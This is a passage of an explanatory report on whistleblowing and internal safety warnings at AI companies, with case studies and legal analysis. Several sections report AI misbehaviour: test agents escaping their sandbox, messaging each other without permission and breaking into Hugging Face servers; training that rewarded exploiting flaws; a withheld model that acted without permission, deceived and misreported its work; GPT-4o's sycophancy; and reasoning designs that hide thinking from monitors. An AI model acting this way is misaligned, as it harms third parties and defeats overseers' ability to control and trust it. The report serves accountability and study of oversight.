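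The parties still disagree about whether safety was a reason for the dismissal. Warren and Trahan attribute it partly to "concerns over commercializing advances before understanding the consequences". OpenAI relies on a law firm's review, which it summarised in March 2024 but did not publish in full. According to the summary, the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about the safety of products or the pace of development. Toner's account could still be accurate, because directors can lose trust in an executive over what he tells them about safety reviews without believing that any particular product is dangerous.

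The crisis gives an employee like Hanna a reason to bring directors evidence they can check themselves, such as a missing approval or a test result. A director with only a general warning about a chief executive will find it hard to defend a decision against him.

### What employees know about the channels

There is little public evidence on whether AI employees know about or trust these channels. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of leading AI companies and also ran an anonymous survey. Its *AI Companies*, a page calling on the companies to publish their policies, reports that a large share of insiders did not know about or understand their company's system. One respondent found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A former insider said that managers automatically learned when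 someone had attended whistleblowing training.

AIWI does not say how many people it surveyed or when. Employees who answer a survey by a whistleblower organisation may also be more worried than their colleagues. The answers are useful for identifying obstacles, such as training that reveals who is thinking of reporting, but not for estimating how many employees face them. No AI company has published evidence about itself as good as Boeing's 2016 survey of its certification unit, which had more than 520 participants.

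Some advocates advise against using internal channels at all. AIWI reports that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, involved people who had first reported internally. It also reports that 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers in 2021 had gone to their employers first. The two figures describe different groups, so they cannot show how much riskier internal reporting is. If most people report internally first, most of those who face retaliation will have done so too. Employers also cannot easily retaliate over a report they don't know about. Still, the figures are a good reason to get independent legal advice before filing a serious internal complaint, as AIWI recommends.

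### How outsiders grade the policies

The Future of Life Institute scores each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, such as who is protected and whether there is an appeal. It averages the scores within five groups of criteria and then averages the group scores. The first column of scores below comes from its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) and the second from its 2026 index.

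| Company | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 |

These scores partly measure disclosure, because the institute gives zero wherever it has no information. Anthropic's score for making its policy accessible rose from 0 to 10 after it published the document. Meta's rise may have a similar explanation, since it answered the institute's 2026 survey but is not among the five companies whose answers appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). xAI did not respond to the 2026 survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A year earlier, xAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that its policy was private because it applied only to xAI employees.

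The differences among the top three scores are too small to guide an employee. The institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way reporting, although the company promises it in its policy. Changing that zero to 10 would raise OpenAI's overall score from 5.4 to 5.6. The institute also gave OpenAI full marks for acknowledging reports within a week and answering within three months, but those deadlines appear only in the policy's procedure for misconduct. An employee reporting an AI safety concern could therefore count both scores as zero, which would lower the overall score from 5.4 to 4.6.

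AIWI assessed OpenAI's policy separately in January 2026 and called it the most comprehensive at any leading AI company. It found that the new version fully or partly met 8 of its 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. One improvement was the central role of the Compliance team. The older channels had run through the legal department, which would also have to defend the company against a whistleblower, as Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out. AIWI still could not tell how independent Compliance was from the company's executives.

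The two graders disagree about whether OpenAI has a separate process for complaints against senior leaders. AIWI found none in the company's published policy, while the institute gave it full marks for having one. The institute also used survey answers, which may explain the difference. Before filing such a complaint, an employee should ask Compliance who would receive it.

The institute's broader grades for governance and accountability also reflect company structure and past treatment of employees. A panel of seven outside experts gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-minus, Meta a D-plus and xAI an F. The experts had to rely largely on what companies chose to disclose, and none of the five companies publishes figures on how its channel performs. Hanna cannot find out how many safety concerns her colleagues have reported, or whether any of them delayed a release. By contrast,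 AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases, mostly in their annual reports.

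## Internal warnings before incidents at AI companies

AI companies publish no figures on their reporting channels, so outsiders usually learn about an internal warning only after something has gone wrong, when someone releases an email or the company explains what happened. Warnings that managers acted on mostly stay private, and so do warnings that turned out to be mistaken. The cases below therefore cannot show how often such warnings are right, but readers can use them to compare what employees warned about with what later caused the harm.

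### Robbie Miller's email at Uber

In early 2018, Uber was testing self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat in the driver's seat of each car to take over if the software failed. On March 13, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's test operations, emailed a long warning to seven executives and lawyers, including Eric Meyhofer, who ran the self-driving unit. Corbett (2018) reports in *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* that The Information published the email that December, after checking its claims with current and former employees.

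Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of the operator's behaviour or the technology. He counted a damaged car nearly every other day in February. He also claimed that some operators seemed poorly vetted or trained, and that Uber rarely fired those who repeatedly drove badly, according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018). Smart Cities Dive reports that he listed incidents Uber had not promptly investigated, including one in which a car drove along a sidewalk. He mainly asked Uber to put a second person back in each car, after it had reduced the crew from two to one, The Verge (2018) reports.

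Five days later, one of the cars hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe at night. The car had one operator. According to the NTSB's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, looked back at the road about one second before the crash.

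The investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's ineffective oversight of operators as a contributing factor. Uber's policy was to dismiss anyone who used a phone while operating a car. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, but it dismissed only nine and retrained the rest. Managers seldom checked the video from inside the cars unless someone had reported an infraction. The NTSB found no evidence that they had ever checked this operator's video, and Uber had given her a performance award a few months before the crash.

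Miller's warning about supervision therefore closely matched the cause. His complaint about vetting and training fits this crash less well, because the operator had completed a three-week course and the NTSB ruled out her experience and knowledge of the system as factors. A second person in the car might have told her to put the phone away, or watched the road for her. Volvo's automatic emergency braking might also have prevented the crash, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. In a simulation described by the NTSB, Volvo's braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements.

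Five days was a short time to hire or reassign enough people for every car, but Uber could have kept the cars off the road until it had enough. Miller left the company that month. Uber closed its Tempe operation in May 2018 and later made Volvo's braking available while its own software was driving. When the email became public, the company said it would resume road testing only after making important safety improvements.

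### The GPT-4o update that seemed slightly off

Unlike Miller, who named a hazard and a remedy, some of the people who tested an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, had only an impression. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update, which the company finished releasing on April 25, 2025, made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

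Before the release, OpenAI had run automated tests and an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version and the company compared their reactions with other users'. Both gave good results. Expert testers had also talked to the model, a step the company informally calls a "vibe check", and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI considered whether these comments alone justified withholding the update, but launched it because the users who had tried it liked it. A week later, the company said this was "the wrong call".

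The testers noticed that something was wrong with the model's personality but didn't identify what. Some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but nobody explicitly raised it during these checks. The company also had no release test for it. The comment "slightly off" gives a launch manager as little to act on as Hanna's remark that her agent makes her uneasy. A tester who had written "it praises bad plans, so please test for that before we release it" would have been much harder to overrule.

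Still, OpenAI uses vibe checks to find faults that its measurements miss, so it could not reasonably expect the testers to support their concerns with measurements. The software developer Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was to trust the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers. The A/B tests were also poor evidence against this fault, because people tend to like flattery and would probably have approved of the update whether it was better or merely more flattering.

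OpenAI cites users' reactions, not a deadline, as its reason for launching. It could also reverse the launch. By Sunday the fault was clear, and that night the company changed the model's instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Nobody can recall a shuttle after lift-off, so going ahead despite a vague doubt is more defensible with software, provided someone is watching for problems. But people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and some could have acted on bad advice before Monday.

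Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat faults such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a fault was a proxy measurement or a tester's judgment. Under that promise, the people who want to launch a model have to answer a tester's doubts, and the tester no longer has to prove that the model is harmful.

### The debate over a user in Tumbler Ridge

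Employees may also warn that a particular user is dangerous. In June 2025, a ChatGPT user in Canada described scenes of gun violence over several days, and OpenAI's systems flagged the account. About a dozen employees debated whether to tell the police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, based on reporting by the Wall Street Journal. Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged leaders to alert the authorities. The leaders decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account.

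On February 10, 2026, about eight months later, the user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Police alleged that she killed eight people and injured about 25 before killing herself, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. It then found her second ChatGPT account, but only after the police named her, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account*.

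OpenAI's policy was to contact the police only about an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others. A spokesperson told The Verge that the logs had not shown active or imminent planning. The company also argued that reporting more users could do unintended harm, according to The Standard. This argument is serious because very few people who write about violence commit it. Suppose 1,000 users a year alarm OpenAI's reviewers and two of them would go on to attack someone. Reporting them all would send the police to 998 people who would not have hurt anyone. But a dozen employees are unlikely to debate every alarming account, so this one may well have stood out.

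Accounts differ on who decided not to report. The Standard, The Verge and The Decoder attribute the decision to the company's leaders, while Fortune (2026) attributes it to the staff themselves. If the leaders decided, some employees objected and were overruled, but if the staff decided, they applied the company's rule and nobody overruled them.

The employees' concern matched the shooting in both the person and the kind of violence. It is much less certain that a report would have prevented it. The police would have had eight months to act, but they might have found no grounds to do so. No release date was involved, so the case is evidence about how OpenAI treats its employees' judgment, not about schedule pressure. Sam Altman apologised to the town in April 2026. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient", and has argued for a national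 threshold for reports by AI companies. With a legal threshold, an employee arguing for a report could cite the law instead of company policy.

### Two employees' emails before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses, so it had disabled some of their usual safeguards. It ran the agents in a *sandbox*, an environment meant to keep them away from the internet and OpenAI's other systems. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI attributes the attack to their attempts to solve the tests. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026).

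On September 29, The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives months before the attack. The Straits Times carried the article as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), and the Indian newspaper DT Next also ran it. The employees wrote in emails that OpenAI was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the company could release the models on time. The employees say OpenAI added no security measures in response to their warnings.

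This is an unusually direct example of schedule pressure. In the Times's account, OpenAI's executives gave the release date as their reason for going ahead and did not claim that the monitoring was good enough. When Ed Pierson asked Boeing to stop its 737 line in 2018, the programme's manager at least replied that quality came before schedule.

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the newspaper that the company was committed to safety, took concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He said OpenAI recognised "a need to move faster" on security and had slowed some AI development. As with Boeing's answer about its 2016 survey, the existence of a reporting channel does not explain why managers rejected a particular warning.

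OpenAI had already published a technical report on the attack, on August 26. It shows that the company had other warnings from its own staff and software while the tests were running. Metz and Stone describe the first in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, and Muncaster's *OpenAI* (2026) covers a mistake by the team that responded to a later one. The dates of the attack come from The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*.

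| Date in 2026 | Event | What OpenAI did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw that agents had reached the internet and were exchanging messages without permission | Let the evaluation continue | Metz and Stone; Sabin |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the agents | On-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation | Sabin |
| July 5 | OpenAI opened a security incident | Responders cleared the agents' messages without realising what they were; by July 8 the agents were exchanging messages again | Muncaster |
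| July 11–13 | The agents attacked Hugging Face | Did not yet know its models were responsible | The Decoder |
| July 18–19 | Employees found clues in internal logs | Was in contact with Hugging Face by about July 20 | The Decoder |

The two employees had warned about a weakness that OpenAI later acknowledged. According to Metz and Stone, the models being tested lacked the systems that normally review and block risky activity. The technical report concludes that the guardrails on OpenAI's commercial products would have identified the attack as unsafe. Disabling some safeguards was reasonable, because testers cannot measure a model's hacking ability if it refuses to hack. But software that only monitored the agents and alerted a person would not have affected the results.

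Better monitoring alone would not have been enough, because a tool raised an alert two weeks before the attack and people then decided to let the evaluation run. The reported emails also did not cover every cause. Sabin reports that OpenAI found its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting flaws in their surroundings. Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed similar escapes by their own models, so the executives' reply to two employees cannot be the whole explanation.

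If Hanna had written one of those emails, she could have asked for a stopping rule along with the monitoring. The rule could have required the on-call engineer to halt any evaluation in which an agent reached the internet, and allowed only a named executive to restart it. Under that rule, OpenAI would have stopped the tests in late May, more than six weeks before the attack. The engineer would not have had to show that the agents were dangerous, and an executive who wanted to meet the release date would have had to approve the restart.

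Nobody outside OpenAI knows why the on-call staff let the evaluation continue on June 27. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning. One possibility is that they had grown used to models escaping their sandboxes, much as Shuttle managers had come to accept damaged O-rings. An anonymous employee told TIME that such escapes had happened before and that the company always tried to patch the holes, according to The Decoder. The employees may also have been overloaded, since OpenAI often ran several evaluations at once and they produced more data than staff could easily follow. OpenAI writes that some early signals could have led to a faster response, but adds that it has the benefit of hindsight.

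Outside researchers described similar treatment to The New York Times. When the security company Hacktron demonstrated a way into OpenAI's systems in July, OpenAI's head of information security called it "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September, another group reported a flaw that exposed users' chat logs, but the report made no progress until one of the researchers contacted friends at the company. These flaws were unrelated to the Hugging Face attack, but the way the reports were handled suggests that getting a warning heard at OpenAI could depend on knowing the right person, which a formal channel is supposed to prevent.

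After the attack, OpenAI said it would isolate its sandboxes, restrict internet access and put more computing power into *chain-of-thought monitoring*, which checks the reasoning a model writes out, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. An early test came on September 20, when an agent in training reached a public chatbot although it was supposed to be offline. The monitoring system alerted staff after 15 minutes, and they stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The response was far quicker than in May and June, but a later review also found unauthorised internet access that nobody had detected.

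### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI researchers raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, a model the company planned to release in October. OpenAI responded by scrapping the release, the Wall Street Journal reported on September 28, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. In internal tests, the model sometimes performed tasks without asking the user's permission and tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than the previous version and at times did not accurately report what it had and had not done.

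Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". But it had become less likely to give up on hard tasks, so OpenAI had to choose between persistence, which customers want, and a lower risk of unauthorised actions. OpenAI plans to study the causes and use the same base model for further training, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026).

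The researchers had better evidence than the GPT-4o testers. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, in The Free Press Journal, reports that the new model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. Such a comparison is easier to act on than an impression, and the results concerned the same kind of behaviour that had just embarrassed the company at Hugging Face. The decision to scrap the launch is consistent with OpenAI's 2025 promise to block launches over faults such as deception, but it does not show whether the company would hold back a model because an experienced tester thought something seemed off.

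The timing made it easier to say no. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models only days earlier, Altman had publicly agreed that the industry should slow down, and state attorneys general were asking about the July attack. The company also had the earlier GPT-6 Astra to sell in the meantime. An engineer who raised the same concern in the spring, before any of this, might have got the reply the two employees got.

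No one can tell whether the researchers prevented an accident, because a withheld model harms no customers, whether or not it would have after release. Companies therefore have little to show for heeding a warning, and employees rarely get public confirmation that they were right. OpenAI still deserves some credit for giving up a planned release the day before its annual developer conference, where it has launched products in the past.

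### How strong the evidence is

Miller's email is the best-documented warning in these cases. Anyone can read it, and federal investigators later examined the same programme with access to Uber's records. The OpenAI emails are weaker evidence because the public has only The New York Times' description of them. Its reporters saw the messages, which is much better evidence than someone's memory, but the article does not name the executives or date the exchange. The newspaper also disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. That makes seeing the full text more important, but it doesn't suggest the messages are false.

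The claim that OpenAI added no security measures after the emails depends on anonymous employees. They would probably have noticed new monitoring of their own tests, but they could have missed a change elsewhere in the company. They had good reason to remain anonymous, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shortly afterwards will have made other employees more cautious. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI confirms that it considered contacting the police and decided not to. The claim that employees urged its leaders to contact the police comes from the Journal's reporting.

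A company's own report is most believable where it admits a mistake. OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent the testers' doubts about GPT-4o or the decision to let the evaluation run on June 27. Its account is less reliable on motives, since the company chooses which of its employees' reasons to publish. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack separately and found that more than 700 agents took part, according to Muncaster. This finding is good evidence about the agents, but not about why executives put the release date first.

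Claims in a lawsuit, such as Briahna O'Neill's against Wisk, are one side's allegations until a court examines them. But lawsuits and official investigations can force a company to hand over documents. Sabin reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack and that other states have asked it to preserve internal documents. If the two employees' emails emerge this way, the most important detail will be when the executives replied, because the danger they were weighing against the release date was hypothetical only until late May, when a team in their own company saw the agents reach the internet.

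## Confidentiality, company documents and disputed dismissals at AI companies

An employee who warns someone outside an AI company usually has to describe something the company treats as secret. Whoever showed The New York Times the emails in which two OpenAI employees had warned executives about weak monitoring may have broken a confidentiality agreement. US law overrides such agreements for disclosures to some recipients, mainly government officials and lawyers, but rarely for disclosures to journalists.

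### What an employee may say, and to whom

Hanna has to keep her company's trade secrets even if she has signed nothing. A *trade secret* is information, such as the internal design of a model, that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to protect. A *confidentiality clause* is a promise in her contract to keep information secret, and it usually covers much more, including test results, launch dates and customers' names.

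A *non-disparagement agreement* is a promise not to criticise a company, and it can forbid remarks that reveal no confidential information. If Hanna resigned and said only that her old employer releases agents too early, she would break such an agreement without disclosing any secret. A *share-forfeiture term* lets the company cancel her shares if she breaks or refuses to make one of these promises.

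Federal law limits each restriction differently, and so does the law of California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

| Restriction | What it covers | When US law overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-secret law | Valuable information the company keeps secret | Reporting a suspected violation of law, in confidence, to a government official or a lawyer |
| Confidentiality clause | Whatever the contract calls confidential | Reporting a possible securities violation to the SEC; in California, reporting a suspected violation of law to a government agency |
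| Non-disparagement agreement | Criticism, even without secrets | The same reports; in California, an exit agreement generally cannot stop someone from telling anyone about unlawful acts at work |
| Share-forfeiture term | Shares of people who break or refuse the other promises | When the company uses it to impede or punish a protected report |

The trade-secret exception comes from the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. An employee or contractor may reveal a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She may also include it in a court filing under seal. Nobody can then sue or prosecute her for the disclosure under federal or state trade-secret law. The act does not excuse breaking into files, and her employer may still try to sue her for breach of contract.

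The words "violation of law" exclude much of what worries AI safety staff. As far as Hanna knows, the three unexplained file deletions broke no law, so the immunity would probably not cover her if she described the agent's design to an official. It might cover her if her company had concealed an incident that California requires it to report.

The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to take "any action to impede" a person from communicating with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The wording of an agreement can be enough to break the rule. In the first case under it, in 2015, the engineering contractor KBR paid $130,000 because it had made witnesses in internal investigations sign a warning that they could lose their jobs for discussing the matter with outsiders without its lawyers' approval. The SEC did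 not know of anyone the warning had actually silenced. The rule also applies to private companies. Monolith Resources, an energy company, paid $225,000 in 2023 over exit agreements that made departing staff give up SEC whistleblower awards.

But Rule 21F-17 covers only securities violations, and selling a dangerous product isn't one. Hanna would need evidence that the company had misled investors, for example by telling them that it fixes every unauthorised deletion before release when it does not. She could then take that evidence to the SEC whatever her contract says. The rule would not protect her if she gave the same evidence to a newspaper or an outside safety researcher.

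### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024. In a statement quoted in Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence. He refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, although doing so put nearly $2 million in vested equity at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

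*Vested* equity is equity that an employee has already earned. In an ordinary severance deal, a company offers extra money in return for a promise, and an employee who refuses is no worse off. Kokotajlo, however, stood to lose pay he had counted on for years. Employees may stay silent because of such a term even if the company never uses it. A former employee with $2 million in equity who sees a 10% chance of losing it over one critical remark faces an expected loss of $200,000.

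The news site Vox described the terms in May 2024. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and had his signature. The signature shows that he approved them, though he may not have read them closely. Within days, OpenAI said it would not cancel vested equity and released former employees from their non-disparagement promises unless the promises were mutual. Sayidali and colleagues attribute the reversal to media coverage and say the law gave Kokotajlo little protection.

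In June, he was one of the 13 signatories of the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". It complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and made four requests of AI companies:

- They should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or take away vested benefits because of it.
- They should set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise such concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
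- They should support open criticism and let employees raise concerns with the public as well as those bodies, provided they protect trade secrets.
- They should not retaliate against someone who publishes confidential information about risks after other procedures have failed.

OpenAI had largely granted the first request before the letter appeared. The last request is the hardest for any company to accept, because an employee could decide that the procedure had failed and publish a secret even after the company had examined the concern and rejected it. The signatories accepted part of this objection and agreed that employees should first use an adequate anonymous procedure, once one exists.

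The following month, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the SEC. They alleged that the company's agreements made no exception for reports to the SEC, required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and made them waive whistleblower awards. If the allegations are accurate, the agreements' wording alone could have violated Rule 21F-17, as KBR's did. OpenAI said that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit paperwork.

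In July 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that some of the company's earlier severance agreements had also included such terms, and that it would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. Employees who leave these companies are therefore freer to criticise them than Kokotajlo was when he resigned. But confidentiality clauses remain, and the most prominent disputes in 2026 were about information that people had allegedly mishandled while they still worked there.

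### An executive dismissed after opposing a launch

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive. She had raised concerns about child safety and, in the previous few weeks, objected to a product launch, according to Sayidali and colleagues, who cite a Wall Street Journal report that identifies the product as an "adult mode". OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised and gave the reason as "sexual discrimination against a male employee", which she denies.

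Her case involves no trade secrets, but it is just as hard for outsiders to judge. Discrimination is a proper reason to dismiss someone, and a company that ignored a credible complaint could be sued. Companies also keep such complaints private, partly to protect the person who complained. It would help to know whether the male employee complained before or after she opposed the launch, and whether the people who dismissed her were responsible for that launch. Without such facts, the timing is suspicious but proves little. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger whistleblower laws, concede that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation.

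### Three safety researchers and an outside evaluator

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had worked on the same investigation and on tests of whether models act against their developers' intentions. Wang had co-led the programme that wrote *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

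Before joining OpenAI, they had all worked on a paper about preserving chain-of-thought monitoring. In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies discussed new designs that could reason for longer while writing down less. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel and helped write a similar proposal, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished Wall Street Journal article. He says OpenAI authorised him to speak with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sharing the second proposal with him.

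METR then hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help analyse the logs of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's managers disagreed with some staff about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property, while Korbak warned colleagues that METR would get too little access. Korbak exchanged messages with Greenblatt on OpenAI's chat system and on Signal, a private messaging app.

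On September 1, The Information reported on a technique that allegedly made the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra model harder to see. OpenAI opened a leak investigation within weeks. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set Signal to delete messages automatically. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. A week later, OpenAI called the researchers to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information, and METR has since hired him.

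Researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on October 8 in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. The table combines the letter with their later remarks to Hindustan Times and the posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | Researcher's reply |
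|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, including through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules for the investigation |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | Directors and executives knew of his work, and he removed sensitive details |
| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes |

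OpenAI gave a different account on October 9, saying that the researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". The full statement appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It also told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not link the dismissals to contact with METR. A spokeswoman later said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said that Wang's access to the email account was not itself the problem, but did not explain what was.

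All three researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and they say OpenAI never gave them a written explanation. Korbak believes his warnings about losing the ability to monitor models were the real cause.

### What staff may tell the evaluators now

In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to let outside evaluators work inside the company, as Altman had promised on September 12, and to set clear rules for talking to the evaluators. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end or restrict its work with METR. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations.

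On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the deal with METR covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including misbehaviour that the company's own monitors may have missed. So OpenAI did not end its work with METR, but the fear of restrictions was better founded, since Altman had promised evaluators access like an employee's and the pilot programme gives them less. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal chat system (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

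Under Apollo's terms for the programme, if someone OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. They can publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

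These terms are clearer than the rules Korbak says he was working under, but they rule out a confidential conversation with Apollo. An OpenAI engineer who approached Apollo privately about a dangerous test result would have to expect her employer to find out. The "Right to Warn" letter asked for an anonymous route to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Apollo has the expertise, but nobody outside the approved group can reach it without OpenAI's knowledge.

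Anthropic gave its staff a more permissive instruction in October. According to Hindustan Times, the company told them to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures, that it considers especially likely to leak. Staff can therefore check whether a subject is excluded before they discuss it. Under the same rule, Balesni still could not have discussed some details of the designs that worried him most.

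### Why the motive is hard to establish

OpenAI's account and the researchers' could both be true. The researchers may have broken the company's rules and still have been dismissed for their advocacy, because a company may punish a troublesome employee for a breach it would overlook in a quiet one. Under the contributing-factor test, which applies to aviation whistleblowers, an employee need only show that her report played some part in the decision, but even that requires evidence of what the managers were thinking.

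The best evidence is often how the company treated other people who did the same thing. Suppose 60 OpenAI employees had used Signal to discuss their work with outsiders, and 20 of them had pressed the company about safety. If the company had dismissed two of the 60 at random, the chance that both were safety critics would be only about 11%. Korbak says disappearing messages are a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. If he's right, records of how OpenAI treated other users would be very useful to him in court.

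However, OpenAI would not choose people at random. Korbak and Balesni dealt with outside safety researchers as part of their jobs, so anyone honestly investigating a leak to such researchers would have looked at them early. Their work gave them reason to object, but also more opportunities to break a rule about information.

The disappearing messages protect secrets if someone steals a phone, but they also delete evidence that could clear the sender, which makes the question even harder to settle. Korbak no longer has a complete record to show that he told Greenblatt nothing improper, and OpenAI may be unable to produce a record showing otherwise.

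OpenAI also had other reasons to become stricter. Employees had been warning its leaders about weak security since before the launch of ChatGPT, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. In August, an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work. On October 13, the Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Although the arrest came after the dismissals and concerned a different kind of conduct, OpenAI was plainly worried about secrets for reasons unrelated to the three researchers' opinions. Suddenly becoming stricter can also produce the unfairness they describe, because people may lose their jobs for habits that their managers accepted a few months earlier.

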